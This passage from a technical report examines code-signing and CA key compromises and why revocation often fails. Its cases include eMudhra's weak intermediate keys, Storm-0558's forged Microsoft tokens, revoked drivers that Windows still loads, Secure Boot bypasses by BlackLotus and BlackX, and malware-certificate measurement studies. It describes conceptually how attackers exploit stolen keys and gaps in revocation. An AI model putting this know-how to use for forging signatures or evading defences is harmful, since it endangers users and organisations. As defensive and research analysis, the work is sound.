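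Google received the report at 18:05 UTC, according to its *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), and Chrome had a block in place by 19:45. Google blocked the public keys themselves, so the block also covered Sectigo's second set of certificates. Mozilla received the report at 20:06 and had finished blocking the certificates in Firefox by 22:59, its engineer Jackson told the CA community three days later in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Both browsers download their own lists of blocked certificates, so users did not have to update or restart anything. eMudhra revoked the eight certificates on 18 October. Apple blocked them on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October, according to Jackson's *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website that let people test whether their software still trusted the keys.

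Browser makers could block the eight intermediates this fast partly because doing so broke no websites or programs. eMudhra said that none of the eight had ever issued a certificate to a customer. Removing the root certificate above them was more disruptive, and eMudhra estimated that about 30,000 customer certificates needed replacing. Mozilla removed the root on 20 October, and Google announced that it would follow.

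Programs other than browsers were slower to get protection. Many command-line tools and programming languages trust a list of root certificates stored on disk and do not check for revocation, so they kept accepting the weak keys until somebody updated the list. On Macs, the built-in download tool curl still had the old list after Apple had blocked the certificates elsewhere in the system, and Apple fixed this on 9 November (*The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline*, 2026). The Forum's 460-day limit covers only publishers' certificates, and eMudhra's weak intermediates were not due to expire until April 2040. Brian Fox of the security company Sonatype told Greig that outdated software might keep trusting these intermediates until someone updates it (*Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, 2026).

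### What the certificate logs could rule out

Anyone who looked at one of these certificates in the 17 months before October 2026 could have computed the key and used it to issue more certificates. Stealing a key usually requires a break-in, which may leave traces, but here "nobody had to steal anything", as Helme put it, so there was no intrusion to investigate.

For websites, investigators also had evidence from Certificate Transparency, a system of transparency logs for website certificates. Chrome rejects a website certificate unless a log has recorded it. Google's Chrome Root Program, which decides which CAs Chrome trusts, found that nobody had logged a certificate from the six website intermediates before Chrome blocked them. The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026) reported that a forged certificate therefore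 could not have worked by default in Chrome or any other browser with the same requirement.

This is strong evidence, but only about browsers that require logging. Helme lists curl, Python, Java and package managers among the software that does not check the logs. An attacker could have forged a certificate to deceive one of these programs and kept it out of every log. These programs are attractive targets because many automated build systems use them to download components.

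Code signing has no comparable public log that verifiers require. Anyone who computed one of the two code-signing keys could have issued a certificate in any company's name, for a new key stored in an ordinary file, and signed malware with it. This would have bypassed both the CA's identity check and the hardware rule. Only the victim would have had the evidence, and the impersonated company would have had no log to search. CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, warned that the weak keys could make malicious software appear to come from a trusted publisher. It had seen no malicious use by 21 October, but Otto (2026), in *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys*, noted that it was unknown whether anyone had used the keys. eMudhra said the intermediates had issued nothing to customers, but that covers only certificates eMudhra issued itself.

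Chrome did not need to block the two code-signing intermediates, because it never accepts such certificates for websites. Protecting software depended on the operating systems blocking them, and Microsoft did so on the third day after the report. The two keys that an attacker could have used to do damage without leaving a public record were therefore among the last to be blocked where they posed a threat.

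### Eight more CAs

On 19 October, two days after Wayne's report, eMudhra wrote on Mozilla's bug tracker that the eight RSA keys from the same ceremony had gone through "a different path" in the script and were unaffected. This was wrong, because the script had read those keys out of the HSM as well. It had not shortened them, so they were still as hard to guess as they should have been, but their secret parts had been in the memory of an ordinary computer.

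eMudhra had no evidence that anyone had copied them. It also had no evidence that nobody had, since the logs and files from the ceremony computer could not reliably show how the script had treated the keys. The company concluded that it could not demonstrate compliance with its own rules on moving keys in and out of an HSM, and on 7 November it revoked these eight CAs too. Six were for websites and two for code signing. Unlike the first eight, some of them were in use: eMudhra's list names 195 certificates from these CAs, 29 of them for its own domains and two issued by a code-signing CA.

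The company gave "cessation of operation" as the reason for revoking them, which in the X.509 standard means that the certificate is no longer needed and there is no cause to suspect that the key was compromised. For the first eight, it had used the code for a compromised CA. Participants in the bug-tracker discussion asked why it had not given key compromise as the reason this time. The question was fair, because eMudhra's own report gave cause for suspicion, and anyone who reads only the revocation list would not learn this from the milder code.

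By then eMudhra (2026) had already announced, on 22 October, that its board had decided to stop selling website certificates worldwide. Its chairman said these brought in 1 per cent of its revenue, and blamed the withdrawal on compliance costs, competition from free certificates and amplification on social media. *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026) mentions that the company hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate.

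Browser makers acted without waiting for the investigation. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) said eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the risk was limited to the known weak keys. It therefore announced that Chrome would reject certificates under the company's remaining root if they were first logged after 16 November, while continuing to accept earlier ones. Mozilla adopted the same date.

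This cut-off again relied on the logs, because a CA that Google no longer trusts could put a false issue date in a new certificate. Chrome instead uses the time at which an independent log first recorded the certificate. eMudhra's existing customers kept their websites running, but eMudhra could no longer add new customers. Code signing has no direct equivalent, because a trusted timestamp shows only when one program was signed, and there is no required public record of when the CA issued the certificate.

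### Storm-0558, 2023

Microsoft's failure in 2023 involved login tokens, which depend on signatures much as certificates do. When someone logs in to a cloud service, the identity service issues a signed token that lists the user, the issuer, the service to be used and an expiry time. A mail server that receives the token checks the signature and opens the mailbox without asking for the password. Anyone who has the identity service's signing key can therefore write a token for any account that the key covers, and neither a strong password nor a second login step will keep them out. They can impersonate AI agents that log in with signed tokens in the same way.

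In May and June 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used forged tokens to read mail in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, linked the group to China. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) counted 22 organisations and more than 500 people among the victims, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The intruders took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

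Microsoft had made the key in 2016 for signing in to consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook mailboxes, and had planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, but they stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after a manual replacement contributed to a large outage. Microsoft had no automatic alert for overdue keys. Services kept accepting the 2016 key because it was still on Microsoft's list of current keys. Unlike the code-signing certificates in the previous cases, the key had no expiry date that a verifier could enforce.

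An old consumer key should still have been useless against government mailboxes. Microsoft ran separate identity systems for consumers and for organisations, each with its own keys. In 2018 it began to publish both sets of public keys in one place, for the convenience of applications that served both kinds of customer. From then on, an application reading that common list had to make two checks on a token:

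1. The signature matches one of the published keys.
2. That key belongs to the identity system responsible for the account named in the token.

Microsoft's software library for checking tokens verified that a token had a valid signature from a genuine key, but it did not automatically check whether that key had authority over the account. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the developers of the mail system assumed that the library made both checks when they switched to the common list of keys in 2022. As a result, Exchange Online accepted a token for a government employee's mailbox that was signed with the consumer key.

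Storm-0558 needed both flaws to reach the State Department's mail. If Microsoft had retired the key on time, the group could not have used it to exploit the missing check. If Exchange Online had made the second check, the stolen key would have opened only consumer mailboxes, which would still have been a serious breach.

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff saw an alert about unusual mailbox access on 15 June 2023 and told Microsoft the next day. The alert came from a rule they had written themselves, which used a log of the messages each user opened. Microsoft supplied that log only with its more expensive licences, so an organisation on a standard licence could have had the same intruders in its mailboxes and no record to examine. After criticism, Microsoft agreed to give more customers access to such logs at no extra charge.

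Microsoft stopped its business webmail from accepting tokens signed with the key on 27 June, eleven days after the State Department's warning, and finished replacing the key two days later. Once it understood the problem, it had an advantage over a CA because it ran both the service that issued tokens and the servers that checked them. It did not have to get a revocation notice to millions of other people's computers.

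Microsoft never established how the key was stolen. In September 2023 it said that a system that signed consumer tokens had crashed in April 2021 and that the file recording the system's memory had included the key by mistake. Staff had then moved the file to a less protected network, Microsoft said, where Storm-0558 later reached it using an engineer's account. In March 2024 Microsoft corrected this account, saying it had not found any crash file containing the key. The review board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. The forged tokens that investigators found date from 2023, but if the theft happened in 2021, the group could have used the key for two years before anyone investigated.

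The board contrasted this with Google, which had redesigned its identity system after a Chinese intrusion in 2009. Google gives many of its tokens a unique number and records them in a database when it issues them. A forger with the signing key can still produce a valid signature, but the token fails because Google has no record of issuing it. The drawback is that a service must query the database each time it checks a token, a step that signed tokens otherwise let it skip.

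## Revocations that did not reach the machine

Revoking a certificate has no effect on a computer that never receives the revocation or does not check it. In 2010 Kaspersky warned that Windows would keep loading Stuxnet's driver after Verisign had revoked Realtek's certificate, and in 2026 attackers were still using a driver with a revoked certificate. The check computers run on their start-up software has a similar weakness, although in that case Microsoft itself had signed the dangerous files in good faith.

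### Drivers that still load

DirtyMoe is malware that uses infected computers to mine cryptocurrency and to flood other systems with traffic. It uses a driver to hide itself. Since Vista, 64-bit versions of Windows have refused unsigned drivers, so DirtyMoe's makers signed theirs with certificates that certificate authorities had already revoked. In 2021 the antivirus company Avast, now part of Gen Digital, tested how Windows treats such signatures, and *DirtyMoe* describes the results.

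The researchers first ran an ordinary program that asked for administrator rights and was signed with a revoked certificate. Windows described the publisher as unknown but let the user continue. It checked only the revocation lists stored on the computer, which lacked the relevant one because Windows Update did not deliver it. After the researchers imported the list by hand, Windows blocked the program, even without a network connection.

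They then tried the same remedy on the driver. They imported the revocation list that included its certificate and restarted the computer, but the driver was still running. They concluded that the Windows kernel very probably ignores revocation lists, even those on its own disk. Drivers load before the computer has a network connection, which explains why the kernel can't download the latest list from a CA, but not why it ignores a list it already has. Avast's other reasons, a fast start-up and support for old drivers, are likelier explanations for that.

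A CA revoked one of DirtyMoe's three certificates in April 2011, less than four weeks after it became valid. Avast still encountered files signed with it about 10,500 times in the eight years to 2021, and three-quarters of them were drivers. Another certificate's revocation date is one second after it became valid. The CA presumably backdated the revocation to cancel every signature made with the certificate, but Windows still loaded drivers signed with it.

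The gap still existed in February 2026, when the security company Huntress responded to a break-in at a customer's network. The intruders had installed a genuine driver from EnCase, a computer forensics program. They wanted the driver because it can shut down other programs, and they had a list of 59 security processes to stop. The driver's certificate had expired in January 2010, and the CA had later revoked it.

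Windows accepted the driver because the kernel did not check whether the certificate had been revoked and because a timestamp showed that the driver was signed before the certificate expired. The driver also qualified for the exception for certificates issued before 29 July 2015, the same exception that had allowed malware signed with Nvidia's leaked key. Checking the revocation list might not have been enough, since the signature would have remained valid if the revocation took effect after the date of the timestamp. Huntress stopped the intruders before they could deploy ransomware.

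### Microsoft's blocklist and its new driver policy

Microsoft's main answer has been a blocklist of known dangerous drivers, which Windows stores locally and can use without a network. Most entries are hashes of individual drivers, so Microsoft can block one without disabling everything else from the same publisher. The list can also include certificates that criminals have used to sign malware. Help Net Security's *Why a decade-old EnCase driver still works as an EDR killer* notes that attackers can use a dangerous driver freely until somebody adds it to the list.

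For years, updates to the list did not reach many computers. The Stack reported in 2022 that the security analyst Will Dormann had found a fully patched Windows 10 machine that still had block rules from December 2019. Microsoft (2022) acknowledged that it had been updating the list only with full releases of Windows, and fixed this in October of that year.

The blocklist has been on by default since the 2022 update of Windows 11. Microsoft typically revises it once or twice a year, offers newer versions as optional updates, and often holds back entries that would break existing products. The blocklist has made old drivers less useful to attackers, but it did not stop the EnCase driver.

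Microsoft introduced a policy in April 2026 that goes much further. Under an older programme, outside CAs had issued certificates to driver makers, who kept their own signing keys. Waxman (2026), writing for Microsoft in *Advancing Windows driver security*, says this led to abuse and credential theft. Microsoft ended the programme in 2021, and all the certificates have expired, but Windows continued to trust drivers signed with them. Under the new policy, recent versions of Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025 load only drivers that Microsoft has checked and signed, plus an allow list of reputable older ones. This should keep out DirtyMoe's driver even if the kernel has no record that its certificate was revoked.

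The policy starts in an evaluation mode on each computer, in which Windows records the drivers it would have blocked but still loads them. A Windows 11 computer begins to enforce the policy after 100 hours of use and three restarts without loading any such driver. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, loading one resets both counts to zero. A PC that needs an old driver for laboratory equipment could stay in evaluation mode indefinitely, and Windows would then load DirtyMoe's driver as well.

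The allow list includes some publishers as well as individual drivers. An entry for a publisher might cover anything signed with that publisher's old key, including malware if someone has stolen the key.

### Secure Boot's two lists

A computer's firmware is the built-in software that runs first and starts the operating system. Malware that takes control at this stage, called a bootkit, runs before the defenses in Windows or any antivirus program are active. Secure Boot is meant to prevent this by having the firmware check each start-up program against two lists of certificates and hashes, one allowed and one forbidden. The firmware runs a program only if the allowed list covers it and the forbidden list does not.

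Most PC makers put Microsoft's certificates on the allowed list. Some cover Windows' own start-up programs, and others cover outside companies' programs, such as Linux loaders and disk-encryption tools, which Microsoft signs on request. Forbidding a certificate would disable every program signed under it, so Microsoft usually forbids the hash of the flawed program instead.

The forbidden list is stored in a small memory on the computer's main board, typically with room for about 32 kilobytes. In 2020 researchers disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB 2, the program that starts most Linux systems. Blocking the affected files meant adding three certificates and 150 hashes to the list, which used 10 kilobytes, nearly a third of the space.

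Updating the list is also risky. If it forbids the program that a computer uses to start Windows, the firmware won't run that program, and the computer can't start up and download a correction. Administrators therefore have to replace the program, and any recovery disks that contain it, before forbidding it.

Microsoft and the Linux developers have since added version numbers to their start-up programs. When they fix a flaw, they raise the lowest acceptable number, which blocks every earlier version without a long list of hashes. But on Linux systems, a small start-up program called a shim enforces these numbers instead of the firmware, and shims made before this system don't check them.

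### Eleven forgotten programs

In July 2026 ESET described 11 such old shims, all signed by Microsoft. A shim lets Linux developers release updates without asking Microsoft to sign each one. Microsoft signs the shim, which contains the developer's own certificate, and the shim uses that certificate to check the next program. A machine that trusts one shim therefore trusts everything signed with the developer's key. Some of the 11 shims accepted fewer than ten other programs, while others accepted close to a hundred. These programs dated from 2013 to 2025, and many of the older ones had publicly known flaws.

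The shims came from several Linux distributions, PC diagnostic tools and software that Finland's school-leaving examination board used. Computers that had never run these products were vulnerable too, because an attacker could bring a copy. ESET estimated that the shims undermined Secure Boot on most computers with this kind of firmware. The main exception was a class of high-security Windows 11 PCs that should not accept outside companies' start-up programs by default.

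ESET reported the problem on 16 February 2026. The companies involved planned to update the forbidden list in May but postponed the update, and Microsoft released it on 9 June, sixteen weeks after the report. The certificate behind the signatures expired on 27 June, but this would not have helped because Secure Boot ignores expiry dates.

There may well be more of these shims. Since 2017, reviewers have examined new ones in a public repository before Microsoft signs them, but nobody has a complete record of those signed earlier, so Microsoft can block only the ones that someone still knows about.

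### BlackLotus and BlackX

BlackLotus was a bootkit that criminals began to advertise in late 2022. ESET (2023) found that it worked on fully patched Windows 11 machines by exploiting a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in January 2022. The fix gave each computer a corrected start-up program, but the old versions still had valid signatures. Microsoft knew these versions were dangerous, but they were not on the forbidden list, so the malware brought its own copies. In June 2023 the NSA's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* warned administrators not to consider the threat fully remediated.

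Microsoft later offered a stronger remedy, forbidding the 2011 certificate under which its old Windows start-up programs were signed, but left administrators to apply it by hand. The caution is understandable, since a computer would not start if it forbade that certificate before receiving a start-up program signed under the newer 2023 one. In July 2026, more than four years after the original fix, ESET wrote that Microsoft would soon add the 2011 certificate to the forbidden list.

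Attackers took advantage of the delay. In October 2026 Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (2026) reported a similar bootkit that exploits the same flaw. It had appeared early in the year at diplomatic organisations in Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan, according to The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026). The researchers suspect APT41, a hacking group linked to China. The intruders needed administrator rights to install BlackX, so it served to keep them hidden on a computer they already controlled. The victims had installed the patch but had not carried out the manual revocation. The expiry of the 2011 certificate on 19 October again made no difference.

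In these cases, Microsoft signed real products whose flaws came to light later. Nobody stole a key, and a new key would not have made the old files safer. The number of old flawed programs is limited, so a list of hashes can in principle cover them all. But a thief with a signing key can make a different file for every victim, so the only effective defence then is to stop trusting the key.

### A leaked key that the hardware remembers

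In 2023 an extortion group published files stolen from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI. The firmware security company Binarly found signing keys among them, including keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks firmware before the processor runs it.

So that Boot Guard can recognise the computer maker's key, the maker burns a hash of the public key into fuses in the chipset at the factory. This is permanent, so neither the maker nor malware that has taken over the rest of the machine can substitute a different key. If the matching signing key leaks, no update can make the hardware reject it. An attacker still needs a way to write altered firmware to the computer, and the maker can make that harder, but only replacing the hardware fixes the problem completely.

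MSI's customers were therefore in the position the NIST white paper warns about when it advises against permanent trust anchors. A manufacturer can avoid this by recording several keys at the factory, providing a way to disable each one, and storing the matching signing keys separately.

### Computers that are offline or seldom updated

Even a revocation that Microsoft distributes quickly does not reach every Windows computer. On 20 October 2026, Microsoft blocked eMudhra's weak CA keys through a service that automatically updates Windows' lists of trusted and untrusted certificates. Six days later, it released three special updates for computers that don't receive those lists (Huculak, 2026, *Microsoft rushes three Windows 11 updates for PCs missing certificate trust information*). Some of these computers are on isolated networks, some can't reach Microsoft's service, and some have automatic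 list updates switched off.

Administrators had to find these updates in Microsoft's catalogue and install them by hand. The release notes listed known faults, including failed remote connections and silent USB audio devices, which gave careful administrators some reason to wait. Computers at an isolated site that installed updates on the first day of each quarter would have trusted the weak keys until 1 January 2027, 73 days longer than connected computers.

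Even an online server can miss a revocation if someone sets it up from a saved copy of old software without the necessary fixes. The *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* website lists such fixes for the Linux distribution Ubuntu and the programming language Go.

A computer left unmaintained for long enough may also lose the channel that delivers revocations. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) warns that some of the certificates computers use to recognise the Windows Update servers will expire in May and June 2027. Most computers will get replacements through normal monthly updates, but some versions of Windows need an administrator to act first.

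Downloaded AI models are likely to have the same problem. An organisation may download a model once, copy it to its own storage and use it for years on servers with no internet connection. If its software checks the signature only at download, it will miss any later notice that the developer's key was stolen or the model withdrawn. Checking again whenever the model loads helps only if the server has recent revocation data.

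A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so a list of 10,000 withdrawn model files would need 320 kilobytes, which is too much for Secure Boot's memory but small beside a 14-gigabyte model. The difficulty is getting the list to the server and making the software check it. An operator could bring in a new list with every batch of files and have the software refuse to load any model once the list is, say, 30 days old. But a missed delivery would then shut down a working service, and browser makers had the same objection to hard-fail checks. Where people depend on the service, an alarm may be more sensible than a shutdown.

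An isolated site can also keep its own list of the exact files it has approved. A forged model signed with a stolen key would not be on that list, so the server would reject it even if nobody at the site knew of the theft. The list doesn't protect against a model that the site approved before anyone knew it was forged or faulty. Someone still has to inform the site and remove the model from the list.

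## Measurements of signed malware and of revocation

Case reports cover only the thefts that somebody noticed. Lapsus$ announced that it had robbed Nvidia, and antivirus companies found Stuxnet's drivers, but a thief who signs a few files for a few chosen victims may never appear in a report. A handful of famous cases also can't show how often thieves steal keys, or how often a certificate authority (CA) revokes the certificate afterwards. Researchers have tried to measure both by collecting signed malware in bulk.

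Code-signing certificates are harder to study than website certificates, which researchers can collect from servers by scanning the internet. A code-signing certificate is visible only to someone who has a file signed with it, and no official list exists. The population studies therefore start with files that antivirus software has flagged and identify the certificates used to sign them.

### Early counts

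*Certified PUP* (Kotzias, Matic and colleagues, 2015) analysed 356,931 suspicious Windows programs. About 142,500 of those flagged by antivirus engines were signed. Of the signed files, about 95 per cent were potentially unwanted programs, such as adware, and 5 per cent were malware. Makers of adware can usually buy certificates in their own companies' names, so they don't need to steal a key. Certificate authorities had issued 2,170 of the certificates involved and had revoked 343 of them (15.8 per cent).

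The researchers also found 911 timestamped files whose certificates CAs had revoked. Windows would still accept 655 of these because their timestamps predated the revocation date. Timestamp authorities did not screen out malware. Kotzias and colleagues sent 22 flagged files, some with invalid signatures, to seven of them, and all seven timestamped 20 of the files.

Two years later, *Certified Malware*, by Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, excluded unwanted programs and examined only malware. It used data from millions of computers running Symantec security products, and counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus engines flagged it. This strict test left 189 properly signed files and 111 certificates. CAs had revoked 27 of the certificates.

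To separate stolen keys from certificates obtained by fraud, the researchers looked at what else each certificate had signed. A publisher whose key is stolen has normally signed real products with it, while an impostor who deceives a CA has little reason to sign anything harmless. The researchers therefore suspected theft when the same certificate had signed both harmless and malicious programs. After examining the files by hand, they judged that thieves had compromised 72 of the certificates and that CAs had issued 27 to impostors or shell companies.

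Certificate dealers can defeat this test. *P wave of malicious code signing* describes sellers who check a certificate before selling it to criminals. They sign harmless software with it and submit the software to online malware scanners to confirm that the scanners treat the certificate as valid and harmless. A certificate sold this way would look stolen even though no publisher had lost a key.

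Kim and his co-authors also wrote to 23 publishers whose keys they thought had been stolen. Eight replied that the certificates were theirs, and five of those had not known about the abuse. One said that all its developers could access the machines that stored its keys. There were too few replies to estimate how often publishers miss such abuse, but they confirm that a publisher can lose control of a key without noticing.

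### Estimating what nobody has found

In *The Broken Shield* (2018), Kim and colleagues used mark-recapture, a method from ecology, to estimate how many certificates were being used to sign malware, including undetected ones. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. If a fifth of the next catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

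For certificates, Symantec's data served as the first catch and VirusTotal's as the second. If Symantec has seen n₁ certificates on malware, VirusTotal has seen n₂, and p appear in both sets, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / p

Suppose Symantec has 60 certificates, VirusTotal has 50, and 10 appear in both sets. Symantec has a fifth of VirusTotal's certificates, so its 60 should be about a fifth of the total, which gives a total of about 300. The two sets together contain 100 different certificates, so about 200 are in neither.

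Kim and colleagues repeated the calculation every day from April to September 2017. Their weekly average estimates ranged from 1,004 to 1,786 unrevoked certificates in use for signing malware, excluding an unreliable final week. On average, the estimate was 2.74 times the number observed, so Symantec and VirusTotal together had seen about 36.5 per cent of the estimated total. The paper's summary wrongly presents this as the share that one large antivirus company can see.

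The method assumes that every certificate is equally likely to be found, that the two sets are independent, and that the population doesn't change between the two collections. Calculating each day separately largely satisfies the last assumption, but the other two fail. Security companies share samples, so a certificate in one set is more likely to be in the other. If sharing raised the overlap in the example from 10 to 15, the estimate would fall from 300 to 200. Certificates that attackers use against only a few victims may be in neither set. Both errors make the estimate too low, so Kim and colleagues treat it as a minimum.

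The exact figure of 36.5 per cent is also doubtful because Symantec supplied data only on certificates that CAs had revoked during the study. The comparison therefore omits any unrevoked certificate that Symantec had seen on malware but VirusTotal had not, so Symantec may have known of more abused certificates than the figure implies. The estimate is still good evidence that many abused certificates go unnoticed.

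### Delays before and after detection

A revocation list gives the date each revocation takes effect, which can be in the past, but not the date the CA added the entry. To find that date, Kim and colleagues downloaded 215 lists daily for about five months and recorded 2,617 new revocations. They found files on VirusTotal for 254 of these certificates and measured the time from the first detection of signed malware to the certificate's appearance on a list.

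The average delay was 171.4 days, and the longest was 1,553. The median was only 38 days, so a minority of very slow revocations raised the average. The calculation excludes certificates that no CA had revoked, and including them would make the delays look worse.

At the time, CAs had seven days to revoke a certificate after someone alerted them to signed malware. The CA/Browser Forum (2023) later adopted stricter rules for stolen keys and signed malware. The current 24-hour limit starts when the CA obtains evidence, whereas the 171.4 days began when antivirus engines detected the malware, perhaps long before anyone told the CA. A shorter deadline does not reduce that earlier delay. Zhao and colleagues found in 2026 that CAs still relied mainly on reports from customers and outsiders and rarely monitored the certificates they had issued.

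Zhao and colleagues also report that malware signed with stolen keys was first detected on VirusTotal an average of 66 days after it was signed. The 171.4-day figure covers a different period, from detection to revocation, so the 66 days do not show an improvement. Adding the two figures would not give a reliable total, because they come from different collections of files.

Malware signed with a stolen key took longer to detect, on average, than malware signed with a certificate obtained in the name of a real company (25 days) or an invented one (39 days). A familiar publisher's name may make users less suspicious and antivirus software less likely to flag the malware, but the averages alone can't establish that this is the reason.

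### Three million signed files

Zhao and colleagues conducted the largest study so far, combining files from the public malware collection VirusShare with files from a security company. They kept the files that at least three antivirus engines flagged, which left 3,216,113 signed malicious files dating from 2006 to 2024. About 1.33 million were malware and the rest were unwanted programs.

Most of the malware had invalid signatures, typically ones that attackers had copied from other programs and that did not match the file. Windows detects the mismatch, but a copied signature can still help malware evade antivirus software. In *Certified Malware*, Kim and colleagues added mismatched signatures to known ransomware and found that 34 antivirus products then missed at least one sample they had previously caught.

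The more serious cases were 228,206 malware files signed with 11,797 certificates from public CAs. The CAs had revoked 2,072 of these certificates, or 17.56 per cent. When Zhao and colleagues ran the files through Microsoft's verification tool, which also checks for revocation, 91,346 of them (about 40 per cent) still passed.

CAs had revoked 15.8 per cent of the abused certificates in the 2015 study, 24.3 per cent in the 2017 study and 17.56 per cent in the 2026 data. These figures don't show a trend, because the 2015 sample was mostly adware and the 2017 sample had only 111 certificates. In the latest data, revocations were concentrated among certificates issued since 2019, so CAs may have become more active without catching up on older abuse. One certificate issued in July 2013 was used to sign 2,089 malware files, and its CA had not revoked it.

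Revoking one certificate may not stop an attacker who holds several. Zhao and colleagues grouped certificates that shared a public key or had nearly identical company names, such as two names that differed only because one had a capital I where the other had a lowercase l. In 315 groups, CAs had revoked some of the certificates that signed malware but left others in force. In one case, Sectigo revoked an attacker's first two certificates and then issued the attacker 16 more under fake identities. It eventually revoked seven of the 16.

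### Choosing the effective revocation date

A revocation can fail even if it reaches every computer, because the CA may have chosen the wrong effective date. Suppose a CA issues a certificate on 10 January. A thief copies the signing key on 10 March and uses it to sign malware on 15 April. The publisher, unaware of the theft, signs a new release on 5 May. The CA then learns of the theft and revokes the certificate with effect from 1 June, but the thief still has the key and signs more malware on 20 June. All the files carry trusted timestamps.

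The table shows how a computer that checks revocation properly would treat each file under three possible effective dates.

| File | Effective 1 June | Effective 15 April | Effective 10 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine release, 1 February | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
| Malware, 15 April | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Genuine release, 5 May | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Malware, 20 June | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |

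With the June date, the April malware stays valid indefinitely. Moving the date back to 15 April blocks it, along with the publisher's May release. Using the date of the theft, 10 March, would treat these four files the same way as 15 April and would also block any undiscovered malware that the thief signed in March or early April. But the CA may not know when the theft happened. A file without a timestamp would fail under all three dates, because nothing proves when it was signed.

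Hard revocation, as in the last column, takes effect from the day a certificate was issued, while soft revocation takes effect from a later date. Kotzias and colleagues proposed hard revocation for certificates that attackers had obtained by deceiving a CA. These attackers can sign and timestamp a large stock of malware before releasing any of it, and a soft revocation would leave the whole stock valid. Hard revocation does little harm in such cases because no genuine software depends on the certificates, which is why DigiCert could use it in April 2026.

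A hard revocation disables everything the publisher ever signed with the stolen key. A soft revocation takes effect from a chosen date, so it can spare releases signed before the theft. Zhao and colleagues found that 77.78 per cent of certificates with stolen keys were also used to sign harmless software after the theft, so in most cases even the best possible date would have disabled some genuine programs.

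According to *Certified Malware*, Verisign dated its revocation of the Realtek certificate that Stuxnet's makers used to the day they signed the malware. The revocation therefore also invalidated Realtek's signatures on its own later releases.

Kotzias and colleagues warn that a malware author could also trick a CA into choosing a soft date by falsely reporting that his key was stolen. If the CA revoked only from the date of the supposed theft, the signatures on his earlier malware would remain valid. They suggest keeping a record of each customer's past revocations, so that repeated claims of theft would count against the customer.

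The rules on dates were unclear for years. The certificate standard has a separate field for the date a certificate became invalid, but software commonly ignores it and uses the revocation date. The CA/Browser Forum (2021) therefore decided that CAs should use the revocation date to mark when a code-signing certificate first became invalid, even if that date is in the past. A CA may change the date later if it finds a more suitable one. In the example, the CA could start with 1 June and move the date to 15 April once somebody found the malware. At a meeting in March 2023, members of the CA/Browser Forum (2023) noted that the underlying internet standard doesn't allow backdating, but they called backdating an important tool for code signing.

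CAs have often set revocation dates too late. The summary of *The Broken Shield* lists 62 certificates whose wrong dates left 402 malicious files valid, but its detailed analysis gives 45 certificates and 250 files, with errors ranging from one day to 1,019 days.

Zhao and colleagues examined 1,354 revoked certificates that had signed timestamped malware. CAs set the revocation date too late for 322 of them (23.78 per cent), which left the signatures on 2,792 malicious files valid. The CAs had used hard revocation, which can't be too late, for 941 of the certificates. All 322 errors must therefore be among the 413 soft revocations, an error rate of 78 per cent. This is a minimum, since the researchers could compare the dates only with malware they knew about.

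Such a high failure rate is a strong argument for hard revocation when a certificate has signed malware and the publisher can replace its software quickly. CAs seem to have moved in this direction. Hard revocations made up 30 per cent of revocations in the 2015 study and 69.5 per cent in the 2026 one, although the earlier data was largely adware.

### Ghost certificates

Sometimes a computer cannot find out that a certificate has been revoked. Among 145,582 code-signing certificates, Kim and colleagues found 788 that gave no address for either a revocation list or an OCSP server. Thirteen revocation lists were never available during their observations, and the web domain that had hosted one of them was for sale. CAs had also removed 278 revoked certificates from their lists. One CA said its system had been deleting certificates when they expired, and it fixed the fault after the researchers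 contacted it. Windows generally soft-fails, accepting a signature when it cannot get the certificate's revocation status, so the signature on malware signed with such a certificate can remain valid.

Zhao and colleagues identified a more fundamental problem in 2026. Of the 11,797 certificates that had signed malware, 9,725 were still unrevoked, and 3,789 of these met the conditions under which a CA can no longer revoke them. They call these ghost certificates. The problem develops in four steps:

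1. An intermediate CA issues a certificate, and someone uses it to sign and timestamp malware.
2. The publisher's certificate and the intermediate CA's own certificate both expire. Windows still accepts the malware, because the timestamp shows that it dates from before they expired.
3. Somebody discovers the malware and reports it. To revoke the certificate, the CA must publish a signed revocation list or a signed OCSP answer. By default, Windows checks that signature against the certificate of the intermediate CA that issued the publisher's certificate.
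4. The intermediate CA's certificate has expired, and the CA may have destroyed the matching key. It can no longer sign a revocation that Windows will accept.

Windows thus accepts the malware even though the CA certificate has expired, but the expiry still stops the CA from revoking the certificate used to sign it. Destroying old keys is normally good practice, and would have protected Nvidia. A European standard for CAs, ETSI EN 319 411-1, requires them to destroy the keys of expired intermediates. But a CA, unlike a publisher, may still need its old key to revoke certificates it issued years before.

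The issuing CA's certificate had expired for 3,545 of the ghost certificates and had been revoked for 35. CAs that had gone out of business issued 411. Some certificates fall into more than one of these groups. Zhao and colleagues got these numbers from revocation data. They didn't ask a CA to attempt all 3,789 revocations, but one major CA confirmed that an expired intermediate certificate prevented it from revoking a certificate they had reported.

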